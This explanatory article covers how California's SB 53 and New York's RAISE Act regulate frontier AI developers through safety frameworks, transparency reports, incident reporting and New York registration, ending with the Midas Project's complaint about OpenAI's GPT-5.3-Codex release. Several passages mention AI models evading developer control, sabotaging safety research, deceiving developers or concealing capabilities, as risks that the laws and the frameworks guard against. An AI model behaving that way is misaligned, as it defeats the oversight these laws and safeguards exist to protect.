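# How California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate frontier AI through disclosure and incident reporting

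## What the two laws require and how they differ from an approval system

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are state laws on the safety of the artificial intelligence models trained with the most computing power. Companies that build these models must publish how they assess and reduce the risk of a catastrophe, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about serious incidents. Neither law requires an official to approve a model before its release or gives officials a set period to object. A company that breaks the rules may face a lawsuit and a fine.

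Both laws apply to frontier models. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI system, of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude, trained using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later training. Anyone who has trained such a model, or begun to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer whose corporate group took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year is a large frontier developer and has more duties.

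State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, as his office announced in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. In New York, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, and on 27 March 2026 she signed an amendment that replaced its text with one much closer to California's, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the state opened a registration portal for large developers on 10 November 2026, as reported in Infobae's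 *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), developers send incident reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which also coordinates the state's response to fires and earthquakes. Cal OES must review the reports and may share them with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From 1 January 2027, it must also produce a yearly report with anonymised totals. The Department of Technology advises the Legislature each year on whether the law's definitions still fit the technology.

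New York gave these jobs to a new office, Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), inside its Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amending bill, DIGIT reviews incident reports much as Cal OES does, but it may also write regulations, including further reporting requirements. It charges large developers for the cost of administering the law, publishes a list of those that have registered, and from 2028 may recommend changes to the law in its annual report.

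In California, only the Attorney General, currently Rob Bonta, can sue for civil penalties under SB 53. New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, has the same role under the RAISE Act, and private parties cannot sue over violations of that law. On 17 November 2026, James announced a unit that will lead enforcement. *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the unit. DIGIT itself can impose penalties only for registration-related failures, and only after notice and a hearing.

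Four duties make up the core of both laws:

- A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, the document in which it explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk.
- Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or at the moment it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, which means making the model available to outsiders for purposes other than mainly developing or evaluating it.
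- Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident, one of four listed kinds of event, to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it and to DIGIT within 72 hours of concluding, or having good reason to believe, that it happened.
- A large frontier developer must send the state, normally every three months, a confidential internal-use summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from its own use of its models.

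California adds protection for employees who report dangers. New York adds the registration document, which it calls a disclosure statement.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Most of these duties depend on the meaning of "catastrophic risk". A framework is a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risks, an internal-use summary covers assessments of them, and a large developer's transparency report must summarise the results of its assessments. Two of the four kinds of critical safety incident are also defined using the term. The duties that do not depend on it are modest. A smaller frontier developer's transparency report covers matters such as intended uses and supported languages, and the other two kinds of incident require an actual death or bodily injury.

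The definition is the same in both states, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. It has several parts, and a risk must satisfy all of them. The risk must be foreseeable and material. It must be a risk that a frontier developer, by developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must be doing at least one of three things:

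- helping, at the level of an expert, to create or release a nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapon;
- acting with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, where the conduct is a cyberattack or would, if a human had committed it, be murder, assault, extortion or theft (including theft by false pretense);
- evading the control of its developer or its user.

Some published summaries misstate this definition. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, otherwise a clear guide to the law, lists the casualty and damage figures as a fourth alternative to the three kinds of conduct, but in the statute the figures apply to all three. A model that escapes its developer's control therefore presents a catastrophic risk only if there is a foreseeable and material risk that the escape will lead to harm on the stated scale. Mondaq makes the definition too narrow by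 attaching to the third kind of conduct a condition that belongs to the definition of a critical safety incident.

The condition about human oversight narrows the definition more than one might expect. A criminal who directs a model step by step through a break-in at a bank is supervising it, so on a plain reading the attack falls outside the second item no matter how much money is stolen, though a court might take a stricter view of what makes supervision "meaningful". Weapons assistance has no such condition, since the danger there is that the model gives expertise to a person with bad intentions.

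The definition expressly excludes some risks. A developer need not count the risk from information that its model outputs if the same information is publicly accessible, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model trained on broad data; a frontier model is a foundation model above the computing threshold.) This exclusion would cover a toxin recipe found in a chemistry textbook, but not one supplied only by a rival company's chatbot. The definition also excludes the lawful activity of the federal government and harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. The last exclusion adds little, because the definition already requires a material contribution. A fall in the value of equity does not count as property damage. If an AI-driven cyberattack reduced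 the value of a company's shares by $20 billion, that loss would not count towards the $1 billion, although the destruction of the company's other property, tangible or intangible, would.

The definition of catastrophic risk specifies the size of the harm but gives no figure for its probability. The risk must be "foreseeable and material," and large developers use their frameworks to set the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose such a risk. Two companies could apply different thresholds to similar models and reach different conclusions without either obviously breaking the law. The definition also omits types of harm that other AI legislation addresses, such as discrimination and job losses. It does not cover a large number of small, unconnected injuries, because the harm must come from one incident.

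### One release date under three designs

Governments can regulate dangerous products in several ways. Under an approval regime, a company may not release a product until an authority approves it, as US federal law requires for new medicines. Under a review period, a company must notify an authority and wait a fixed time before release, during which the authority may object. American merger control works roughly this way. A publish-and-report law requires disclosure and incident reports and punishes breaches, but companies do not need an official's consent to release a product.

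Suppose a developer has finished a frontier model and wants to release it on 1 March 2027. For the second design, suppose also a 30-day review period.

| Design | Who decides | When | If the authority does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval regime | The authority | At some point after the developer applies; the developer must have its answer by 1 March | The developer cannot release the model |
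| Notice with a review period | The developer, unless the authority objects | The developer gives notice by 30 January; the authority has until 1 March to object | The developer releases the model on 1 March |
| Publish-and-report law | The developer | Whenever it likes, provided that it publishes its report by the moment of release | The developer releases the model on 1 March, and would have been free to do so earlier |

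The last column matters most in practice, because a new office with few staff will often do nothing. Under an approval system, its backlog delays every developer, including careful ones. With a review period, a backlog lets models go out unexamined, though officials who spot a problem can still act before the public has the model. Under a publish-and-report law, the office's speed doesn't affect the release. Officials can read the transparency report when everyone else can, which may be the moment the model is released.

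SB 53 and the RAISE Act are both of this last type. Each lets a developer publish its transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deployment, and neither requires the developer to send the report to an official in advance. The internal-use summaries may give Cal OES or DIGIT information about a model the company has not released, but the laws give these offices no power to object. If the developer in the example published no report on 1 March, or a misleading one, the Attorney General could sue for a penalty, but the model would meanwhile stay on the market unless the company withdrew it or another law required its removal.

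New York requires large frontier developers to register, but it does not license their model releases. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and its contact persons, and the RAISE Act does not provide for DIGIT to judge a model's safety before accepting the filing. A statement lasts two years, however many models the company releases in that time, unless ownership of the model or the reported information changes. A developer does need DIGIT's agreement to send its internal-use summaries on a schedule other than quarterly, whereas in California it can choose another reasonable schedule and inform Cal OES.

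Both laws contain one condition on release that has some force, and the developer writes it. A large developer's framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model, and the company must comply with that framework. If the framework says the company will not release a model above a certain level of danger without certain protections, releasing it anyway is a violation. The company still decides first whether it has met the condition, and any state enforcement comes after the release.

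### The position in December 2026

Officials in California want to move away from this design, though their plans were still proposals at the start of December. In November the state's Government Operations Agency recommended that the state set safety standards itself, require independent testing and acquire the power to order an emergency shutdown (governor's office, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Saxena reported in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom wanted lawmakers to pass the changes before he leaves office. That timetable looks doubtful. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reported that four lawmakers had drafted bills and that Newsom planned an order to get state agencies ready for them. But with a new Legislature due to take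 its seats on 7 December, it reported, the decision on a special session would more probably fall to Governor-elect Xavier Becerra. Becerra has also promised to put independent verification and shutdown authority into law.

If California added a shutdown power to SB 53, developers could still release models without prior approval. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials could halt a model if they had compelling evidence that a catastrophe was imminent or that people were in serious danger of losing control of the model. The order would take effect immediately, and a court would review it afterward. The mandatory testing could bring California closer to an approval system, depending on whether the final statute lets a company release a model that has failed its tests.

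Hochul said in September that she was considering additions to New York's RAISE Act, including emergency shutdown mechanisms, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026).

Congress could change the effect of both laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The original bill would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full revised text had not appeared by the end of that month.

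## Working out who is covered and registering in New York

To determine its status under either law, a developer has to check, in order, whether its model is a foundation model, whether training used more than 10^26 operations, and how much revenue its corporate group had last year. California and New York define all of these terms the same way. If a company's status differs between the two states, it is usually because New York limits its law to models with a connection to the state and exempts some academic work.

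### Counting the computing

California's definition of a foundation model, which New York copied, requires broad training data, general output and adaptability to a wide range of distinct tasks. The models behind chatbots easily meet this definition, but a weather-forecasting model does not, however much computing went into it. A model trained only on DNA and protein sequences is harder to classify. It may handle many biological tasks, and it may help someone design a pathogen, but neither law defines "broad", and its developer could argue that biological sequences alone are not a broad data set.

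The computing threshold of 10^26 operations is the same for every foundation model. A chip that sustains 4×10^14 operations per second during training would need almost 8,000 years to perform that many, and 32,000 such chips would need about three months.

Later training counts towards the total, including fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), reinforcement learning (training in which the model attempts tasks and the developer strengthens the behaviour that scores well) and other material modifications. For example, a model trained with a base run of 7×10^25 operations and then 4×10^25 operations of reinforcement learning is a frontier model, because the total of 1.1×10^26 passes the threshold even though neither stage does so alone.

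If the company planned both stages from the start, it became a frontier developer the day the base run began, because the computing it intended to use counts. If it decided to add the reinforcement learning only after that, it became a frontier developer later.

The compute used for small updates also counts toward the threshold of 10^26 operations. Suppose a company has a model trained with 9.5×10^25 operations and adds 2×10^24 more each month. The third update brings the total to 1.01×10^26, which makes the model a frontier model. The company must then publish a transparency report when it deploys that version, even if users barely notice a difference from the previous one.

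It is not always clear which computing a developer must count. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many attempts, which can take more computing than the training updates that follow. The natural reading is that both count, since the developer does both to train the model. It is less clear whether a developer should count abandoned experiments or the computing it used to generate artificial training data. In New York, DIGIT could settle these questions through regulations implementing the law. SB 53 gives no California agency a comparable power over the definitions.

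### Counting the revenue

The $500 million threshold for a large developer applies to the combined gross revenue of the developer and its affiliates. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) notes that New York's revenue threshold matches California's, whereas the threshold in the June 2025 New York bill was based on a developer's spending on computing.

An affiliate is any person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. A developer with $450 million in revenue and a sister company with $200 million therefore counts as having $650 million, which makes it large. The revenue need not come from AI, so a laboratory with no sales is large if a retailer with $20 billion in revenue controls it. An investor with a minority stake and no control is not an affiliate, so its revenue does not count, although neither law defines control.

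Because the test looks back to the previous calendar year, a company's status changes only on 1 January unless its affiliates change. Suppose a developer had $300 million in revenue in 2025, and its 2026 revenue passes $500 million in October. It becomes a large developer on 1 January 2027, the day New York's law takes effect, and remains one through December even if its revenue falls. Neither law gives a newly large developer extra time to write its framework, so a company growing at this pace has to prepare before its accounts for the year are final. An acquisition could change a developer's status mid-year. If a company that earned billions in 2026 buys a small frontier developer in June 2027, their revenues apparently count together from the day the sale closes.

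These are the duties that follow from each status:

| Duty | Who owes it | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model | Every frontier developer | Both states |
| Report critical safety incidents | Every frontier developer | Both states |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk | Every frontier developer | Both states |
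| Leave employees who work on these risks free to report dangers, and tell them of their rights | Every frontier developer | California |
| Write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Both states |
| Summarise assessments of catastrophic risk in the transparency report | Large frontier developers | Both states |
| Send the state internal-use summaries | Large frontier developers | Both states |
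| Make no materially false or misleading statement about following the framework | Large frontier developers | Both states |
| Give those employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company | Large frontier developers | California |
| File a disclosure statement and pay a share of the cost of administering the law | Large frontier developers | New York |

The attorneys general can seek civil penalties under these laws only from large developers, so the difference between the two groups is wider than the table shows. A start-up that raises enough money to train a frontier model but has little revenue would have the basic duties but would not face those penalties.

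### Fine-tuned models and models below the threshold

Many companies adapt models that someone else trained. According to National Law Review's compliance guide *New York RAISE Act*, buying an AI product does not by itself make a business a developer, but a business that fine-tunes or materially modifies a model should check more carefully whether it counts as one.

Suppose a hospital group downloads a model trained with 3×10^26 operations and fine-tunes it on medical records, using another 10^22. The adapted model is still a frontier model, because the original run counts towards its total. On the more natural reading, though, the hospital group is not a frontier developer and owes nothing under either law. The definition refers to a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to pass the threshold, and the hospital group used about one thirty-thousandth of what the original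 developer did.

A court could instead conclude that anyone who modifies a model counts as having used the computing that went into the original. The definition of a frontier developer refers back to the rule on counting, which adds the original training run to later modifications. That reading would cover many hospitals, banks and software firms, and it would be hard to reconcile with the California Legislature's stated aim of not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

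The natural reading is also awkward, because it can leave a frontier model without a frontier developer. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 7×10^25 operations, and an unrelated start-up adds 4×10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. The finished model passes the threshold, but neither company used more than 10^26 operations, so no one would have to publish a transparency report for it. New York's law may still cover the two companies if they planned this together, because the New York State Senate text defines a "person" to include a group acting in concert. SB 53 does not define the word. If the start-up itself had used more than 10^26 operations, it would be a frontier developer on any reading.

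A model trained with 9×10^25 operations is outside both laws, even if it outperforms models above the threshold. This matters more as developers find ways to achieve the same ability with less computing. One way is distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger model's outputs. On a plain reading, the computing used to train the larger model does not count towards the smaller model's total, because the smaller model has its own training run.

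SB 53 includes a legislative finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that more legislation may then be needed. The act encourages frontier developers to report serious incidents involving their other foundation models but does not require it. Its employee protections also cover these models, so a safety engineer at a frontier developer is protected when reporting a catastrophic danger from a model trained below the threshold. This part of the act does not protect engineers at companies that have never trained or begun to train a frontier model.

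### How many companies qualify

No official count of frontier developers existed when New York opened its registration portal in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) pointed out that neither the law nor the state's announcement named a company. Press reports did name companies; The Paypers, a trade publication, listed OpenAI and Anthropic among the developers that have to register.

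Outsiders cannot easily work out how much computing went into training a model, because neither law requires the developer to publish the figure. Researchers usually estimate it by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) by the number of tokens (the pieces of text in the training data) and then by six. For a model with 500 billion parameters trained on 40 trillion tokens, the estimate is 1.2×10^26 operations, just over the 10^26 threshold. If the model actually has half as many parameters, the estimate falls to 6×10^25, well under the threshold. Companies often disclose neither the parameter count nor the token count, and the formula leaves out reinforcement learning, which is even harder for outsiders to measure.

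DIGIT will publish a list of companies registered in New York, which will identify some of the developers covered. The list will not include frontier developers whose revenue is too low to require registration. California keeps no register of frontier developers, whatever their revenue.

### Where New York's law stops

New York's law applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. California's act has no such clause. The difference is small for a commercial model. A Texas company that sells access to customers in Manhattan is presumably deploying its model partly in New York, and National Law Review's guide stresses that an out-of-state headquarters does not exempt a company from the law.

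The limit matters more for models that a company uses only internally. Suppose a developer trains a model in Arizona and lets only its staff in San Francisco use it. If no part of that work involves New York, the RAISE Act does not apply to the model, and the company need not tell DIGIT about its assessments of the model's internal use. California's duty to send internal-use summaries still applies. One engineer using the model from an office in Brooklyn might be enough to make the RAISE Act apply, since the model would then be operating partly in New York.

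New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models, and it exempts Empire AI, a consortium through which New York research institutions share computing power. The college exemption does not cover a Massachusetts university whose frontier model runs partly in New York, because the university is outside the state. It also does not cover a company that professors set up to sell their model, because the company is not a college.

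SB 53 has no academic exemption. A private university in California that trained a model above the threshold would be a frontier developer, and its tuition and hospital fees could make it a large one, because the revenue test covers gross revenue of any kind. Few universities can pay for that much computing today. If the state funds the work, the act also provides for a plan for CalCompute, a public cluster meant to widen access to computing, but it does not exempt researchers who might use the cluster.

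New York's definition of a person ends with "any other nongovernmental organization", which suggests that the law does not cover a government laboratory training its own model. California's act does not directly address whether it covers such laboratories, but it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a frontier developer and a federal body.

### California's yearly review of the definitions

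A threshold set at a fixed number of operations will soon fall behind the frontier, so the California Department of Technology must review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer every year, completing the first review by 1 January 2027. The department must consult academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies, and consider the thresholds used in international standards and federal law. Where a federal law or regulation defines these terms, the department must align with it as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow.

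The Legislature also told the department that a good definition should let a company know, before it starts training or deploying a model, whether the law will apply to it. The test should be simple, and someone other than the developer should be able to check the result.

The present thresholds meet these criteria unevenly. A developer can plan how much computing it will use, but outsiders can seldom verify the amount. Annual revenue is easy to check for a company listed on a stock exchange, though a fast-growing company may not know until December whether it will count as large in January. A test of a model's capabilities would track danger more closely, but it would be harder to apply than adding up operations, and a developer could not know the result before training the model.

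Changing California's threshold of 10^26 operations would require a new act of the Legislature. New York's threshold is also set by statute, so DIGIT can issue regulations explaining how to count operations but probably cannot lower the threshold. If only one state changed its threshold, the two laws would no longer match.

### Filing a disclosure statement in New York

New York's registration requirement is in section 1428 of the state's General Business Law (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*). A large developer must have a current disclosure statement on file and pay its share of the state's costs before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York.

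The statement must include every name the company does business under, the address of each New York office and three contacts who can answer questions from government bodies. DIGIT prescribes the form and may require more information than the statute lists.

Reporting ownership takes the most work. A privately held developer must list everyone who beneficially owns 5 percent or more of it, or did in the previous five years. A beneficial owner is anyone who enjoys the benefits of ownership, even if the shares are in another name. A publicly traded company lists only holders of 50 percent or more.

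In a hypothetical private developer, a cloud-computing company owns 27 percent, a founder 12 percent, an investment fund 6 percent and an employee trust 4 percent. Another fund sold an 8 percent stake in 2024. The developer must name the cloud company, the founder and both funds, but not the trust. If it then sold shares on the stock market and no one held half of them, its list would be empty. The statute is less clear about a private subsidiary of a public company, which seems to fit both rules.

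A developer that files on 15 December 2026 would normally renew its statement in December 2028. If a new investor took a 20 percent stake in June 2027, that would very likely count as a material change and require the developer to renew sooner. Private AI companies that raise money every few months may therefore file far more often than every two years.

DIGIT's published list must leave out the contact details. The RAISE Act exempts incident reports and assessments of internal use from New York's public records law, but not disclosure statements. A journalist could therefore request a company's disclosure statement, subject to the ordinary exceptions in the public records law, and learn who owns the company even if it has never had to publish a list of its shareholders.

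Large developers pay the cost of administering the law in "pro rata shares", but the statute does not specify how to calculate them. Suppose the cost is $6 million a year and six companies have registered. Equal shares would be $1 million each, but if DIGIT divided the cost by revenue, a company with 60 percent of the combined revenue would pay $3.6 million. The total will depend on how large the office becomes. Hochul appointed its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, in September 2026, and WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) reported that more would join him in the following weeks and months. Before his appointment, staff elsewhere in the Department of Financial Services did the preparatory work.

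The department told large developers to register by 1 January 2027, a little over seven weeks after the filing portal opened. A company's status in January 2027 depends on its revenue in the preceding calendar year, 2026, so a company near $500 million had to forecast whether it would count as a large developer before the year ended.

A company that fails to file, or fails to correct false information in its statement, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. A full year without filing would cost $365,000, or about 0.07 percent of revenue for a company that only just counts as large. DIGIT can also order a company to pay any unpaid share of the costs. The daily penalty is in addition to any other liability, and the Attorney General might be able to treat a missing statement as a failure to transmit a required document, which carries a much larger penalty. A state spokesperson declined to explain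 how New York would act against companies that do not register, according to The Paypers.

The penalty clause applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model", a term the law never defines. It does define frontier models and large frontier developers, and a court would probably read the clause to mean a frontier model belonging to a large developer, but a company contesting a fine could point to the missing definition.

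### Whether registration amounts to a licence

The rule that no large developer may operate without a current statement looks like a licence requirement. It applies earlier than most approval systems would, because it covers development as well as release. A company that began training a frontier model in New York without a statement would be in breach before it released the model.

A developer meets the condition in section 1428 by filing a disclosure statement and paying. DIGIT does not have to issue anything in return. The section gives it no grounds for refusing a statement, no time in which to review one, and no procedure for suspending or revoking one after filing. A licence, by contrast, is a means of control because an official can refuse it, as the Department of Financial Services already can when virtual-currency businesses apply for one.

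DIGIT may still be able to object if a statement is incomplete or inaccurate. If a company left out its owners, for example, the office could say that the company had not filed the required statement and begin a hearing on the daily penalty. DIGIT could also use its power over the form to ask for more information, perhaps about safety, but that would not let it reject a company because the answers are alarming.

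A broader regulation would have a weaker legal basis, because the section on DIGIT's rulemaking power does not mention approvals. If DIGIT made registration depend on passing a safety review, a developer could argue in court that the office had created a licence that the Legislature had not authorised. Infobae reported that a new research centre at Binghamton University will work with DIGIT to review companies' safety frameworks, but section 1428 does not make registration depend on the outcome.

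The section provides for penalties and unpaid costs, but it does not authorize an order to shut down a model, even if the company is unregistered. The RAISE Act leaves other laws in place, so a court might find the power to issue such an order in one of them.

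## Writing a safety framework and being held to it

Both laws require a large developer's frontier AI framework to cover the same ten topics. The major developers had published safety policies on these topics before any law required it, though a company's best-known policy is not always the one it treats as its framework under the law.

### What a framework must cover

Three of the matters concern how the developer judges danger. It must describe the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers change these documents, found that in version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, a model crosses one threshold by "substantially accelerating" research and development compared with historical rates. The developer must also describe how it uses outside parties to assess risks and safeguards. OpenAI's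 Preparedness Framework leaves the use of outside parties largely to the company's discretion. Finally, the developer must explain how it builds national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices into the framework. Anthropic's framework, for example, promises a changelog with each material update. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for one, but neither state does.

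The developer must also describe the mitigations it applies in response to the results. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models that pose a high cybersecurity risk, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026). The developer must describe how it reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. Under version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, the people making that decision may consider how much risk the model adds beyond what competitors' models already pose. Finally, the developer must describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, a subject Anthropic says its framework covers.

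Two of the requirements concern models that the public may never use. The developer must describe the cybersecurity that protects unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft or tampering. Anthropic's framework covers this. The developer must also describe how it manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. OpenAI's framework addresses this kind of risk with safeguards meant to stop a model from sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

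The last two matters are internal governance and updating. For governance, OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, whose members judge the evidence on a model before release. For updating, the developer must describe what leads it to revise the framework and how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report. According to a footnote in OpenAI's framework, versions that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or compresses from a model below the company's "High" risk level will ordinarily need no additional safety measures.

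### "Approaches" and "handles"

California requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each of the ten matters, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them.

Suppose a framework's entire entry on outside testing is "We work with independent experts where appropriate." In a California court, the company could argue that this describes an approach, even if a thin one. New York's Attorney General could reply that the entry has no detail, since a reader can't tell who does the testing, when they do it or what the company does with the results. Failing to publish a "compliant document" is a violation in both states, so New York could sue over the wording alone, before the company breaks any promise. The verb "handles" in New York's law also refers to what a company does now, which makes it harder to fill an entry with aims.

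California's Attorney General would have arguments too, because the California Legislature directed courts to construe SB 53 liberally and found that the public needs "standardized, and objective" reporting from developers. A judge might conclude that an empty sentence doesn't describe an approach either. The difference between the states may be one of degree. It concerns only how much a developer explains, so a detailed account of a weak testing programme would satisfy New York's wording.

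New York's second advantage is that DIGIT could issue a regulation on how much detail a framework needs. The New York State Senate's text also lets the office consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, treats the level of detail in frameworks as a choice California still has to make. But SB 53 gives no state agency the power to make rules on the subject, so without a new statute, California would have to rely on guidance or on cases that the Attorney General brings.

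A company that operates in both states will probably publish one framework for both. Any detail it adds to satisfy New York will also bind it in California, because SB 53 requires the company to comply with whatever it has written.

### A standard that the developer writes

Under both laws, the developer writes its own safety rules, and the state can penalise it for breaking them. Neither law sets a safety standard for models. In a September 2025 analysis of SB 53, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called this approach "very light-touch".

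Suppose two developers each find that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and each releases it without outside testing. If the first developer's framework said it "will" obtain an outside test before any such release, and the second's said it "may consider" one, only the first developer has violated its framework on this point, although both models pose the same danger to the public.

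There is a reasonable case for the design. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the companies hold much of the technical expertise. The technology also changes so quickly that a test written into a 2025 statute might already be out of date. And a company can promise more than a legislature would have demanded, which the law then makes enforceable.

Checking whether a company keeps its promises is harder. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Ziosi and colleagues say instead that the approach empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims. The text of the act better supports ARI. SB 53 itself gives no official the power to inspect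 a developer's records or demand proof that it followed its framework, though the Attorney General keeps whatever investigative powers other laws provide.

### The temptation to promise little

A developer held only to commitments it wrote itself has a reason to make few of them, or to make them vague. Many frameworks were already vague before the law took effect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent.

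These scores partly reflect a demanding benchmark, and they measure what companies wrote, not what they did. The findings on wording matter more for enforcement. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant steps, including pausing development, and often left it unclear who made the final decision. All twelve scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk they would tolerate. Stelling and colleagues concluded that outsiders would struggle to determine whether a company had kept such commitments, and a prosecutor would have the same difficulty.

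Both laws partly address this by prohibiting materially false or misleading statements by developers about catastrophic risk, and by large developers about following their frameworks. Neither text limits the rule to official documents, so it seems to apply to blog posts and interviews too. If a company's framework says only that it "may" use outside testers, and its chief executive falsely tells a reporter that outsiders test every model, the statement could be a violation even though the framework didn't promise any outside testing.

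The rule allows a defence for statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. An executive who sincerely says that a model passed every test, without having looked at the results, might meet the first condition but not the second. The defence covers only statements, so a developer that breaks its framework through an honest mistake is still liable, though a court must consider the severity of the violation when it sets the penalty.

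The false-statement rule punishes dishonesty but does not require companies to be specific, so a company can lower its risk of breaking the rule by saying little. Other pressures may do more. Researchers publish scores of the frameworks, and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, logs changes to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. Competitors' frameworks also make it harder for a company to excuse a weak one. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting the best practices found among the twelve would score 54 percent, three times the median, which suggests that most companies could promise considerably more than they do. But these pressures work only on companies that mind looking worse than their rivals.

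### Reviewing, changing and redacting a framework

Under both laws, a large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". A company that reviews its framework and decides to change nothing has met this duty.

If the developer makes a material modification, it must publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. The laws define neither "material modification" nor what counts as a justification, and no official has to accept the developer's reason. A developer could apparently justify dropping a safeguard by stating, truthfully, that its competitors have dropped it and that it can't compete if it keeps the safeguard.

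The 30-day deadline for publishing changes also leaves it unclear which version of a framework binds a developer in the meantime. Suppose a developer loosens a safeguard on 1 June, releases a model under the looser rule on 10 June, and publishes the new framework with its justification on 30 June. It has met the deadline, but whether the release broke its framework depends on which version applied on 10 June. The company could argue that the new version did, because the laws define a framework as "documented" protocols, not published ones. The Attorney General could answer that the published version binds, because a single sentence requires the developer to publish its framework and comply with it. Both readings are arguable, so a careful developer would publish the new framework before releasing the model.

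Developers may redact a published framework where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. A company might, for example, black out the questions it uses to test a model's knowledge of pathogens. Developers must describe the nature of any redaction and the reason for it, as far as the need for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

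The developer must still follow the passages it redacts, but outsiders can't notice a breach of passages they can't read. Neither law requires the developer to send the full text to the state. An Attorney General who doubted a redaction would have to obtain the text through an investigation or a lawsuit, unless, in New York, DIGIT used its rulemaking power to require unredacted copies.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

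The first public test of these rules came five weeks after SB 53 took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the company's first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. According to Fortune (2026), the company said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks, but had taken precautions, including automated monitoring and trusted access to the more advanced capabilities.

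The Midas Project alleged that these precautions were not enough. It argued that at the high level the framework also requires safeguards to prevent the model itself from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or concealing its abilities. The group said that OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release, and had therefore broken both its own framework and SB 53.

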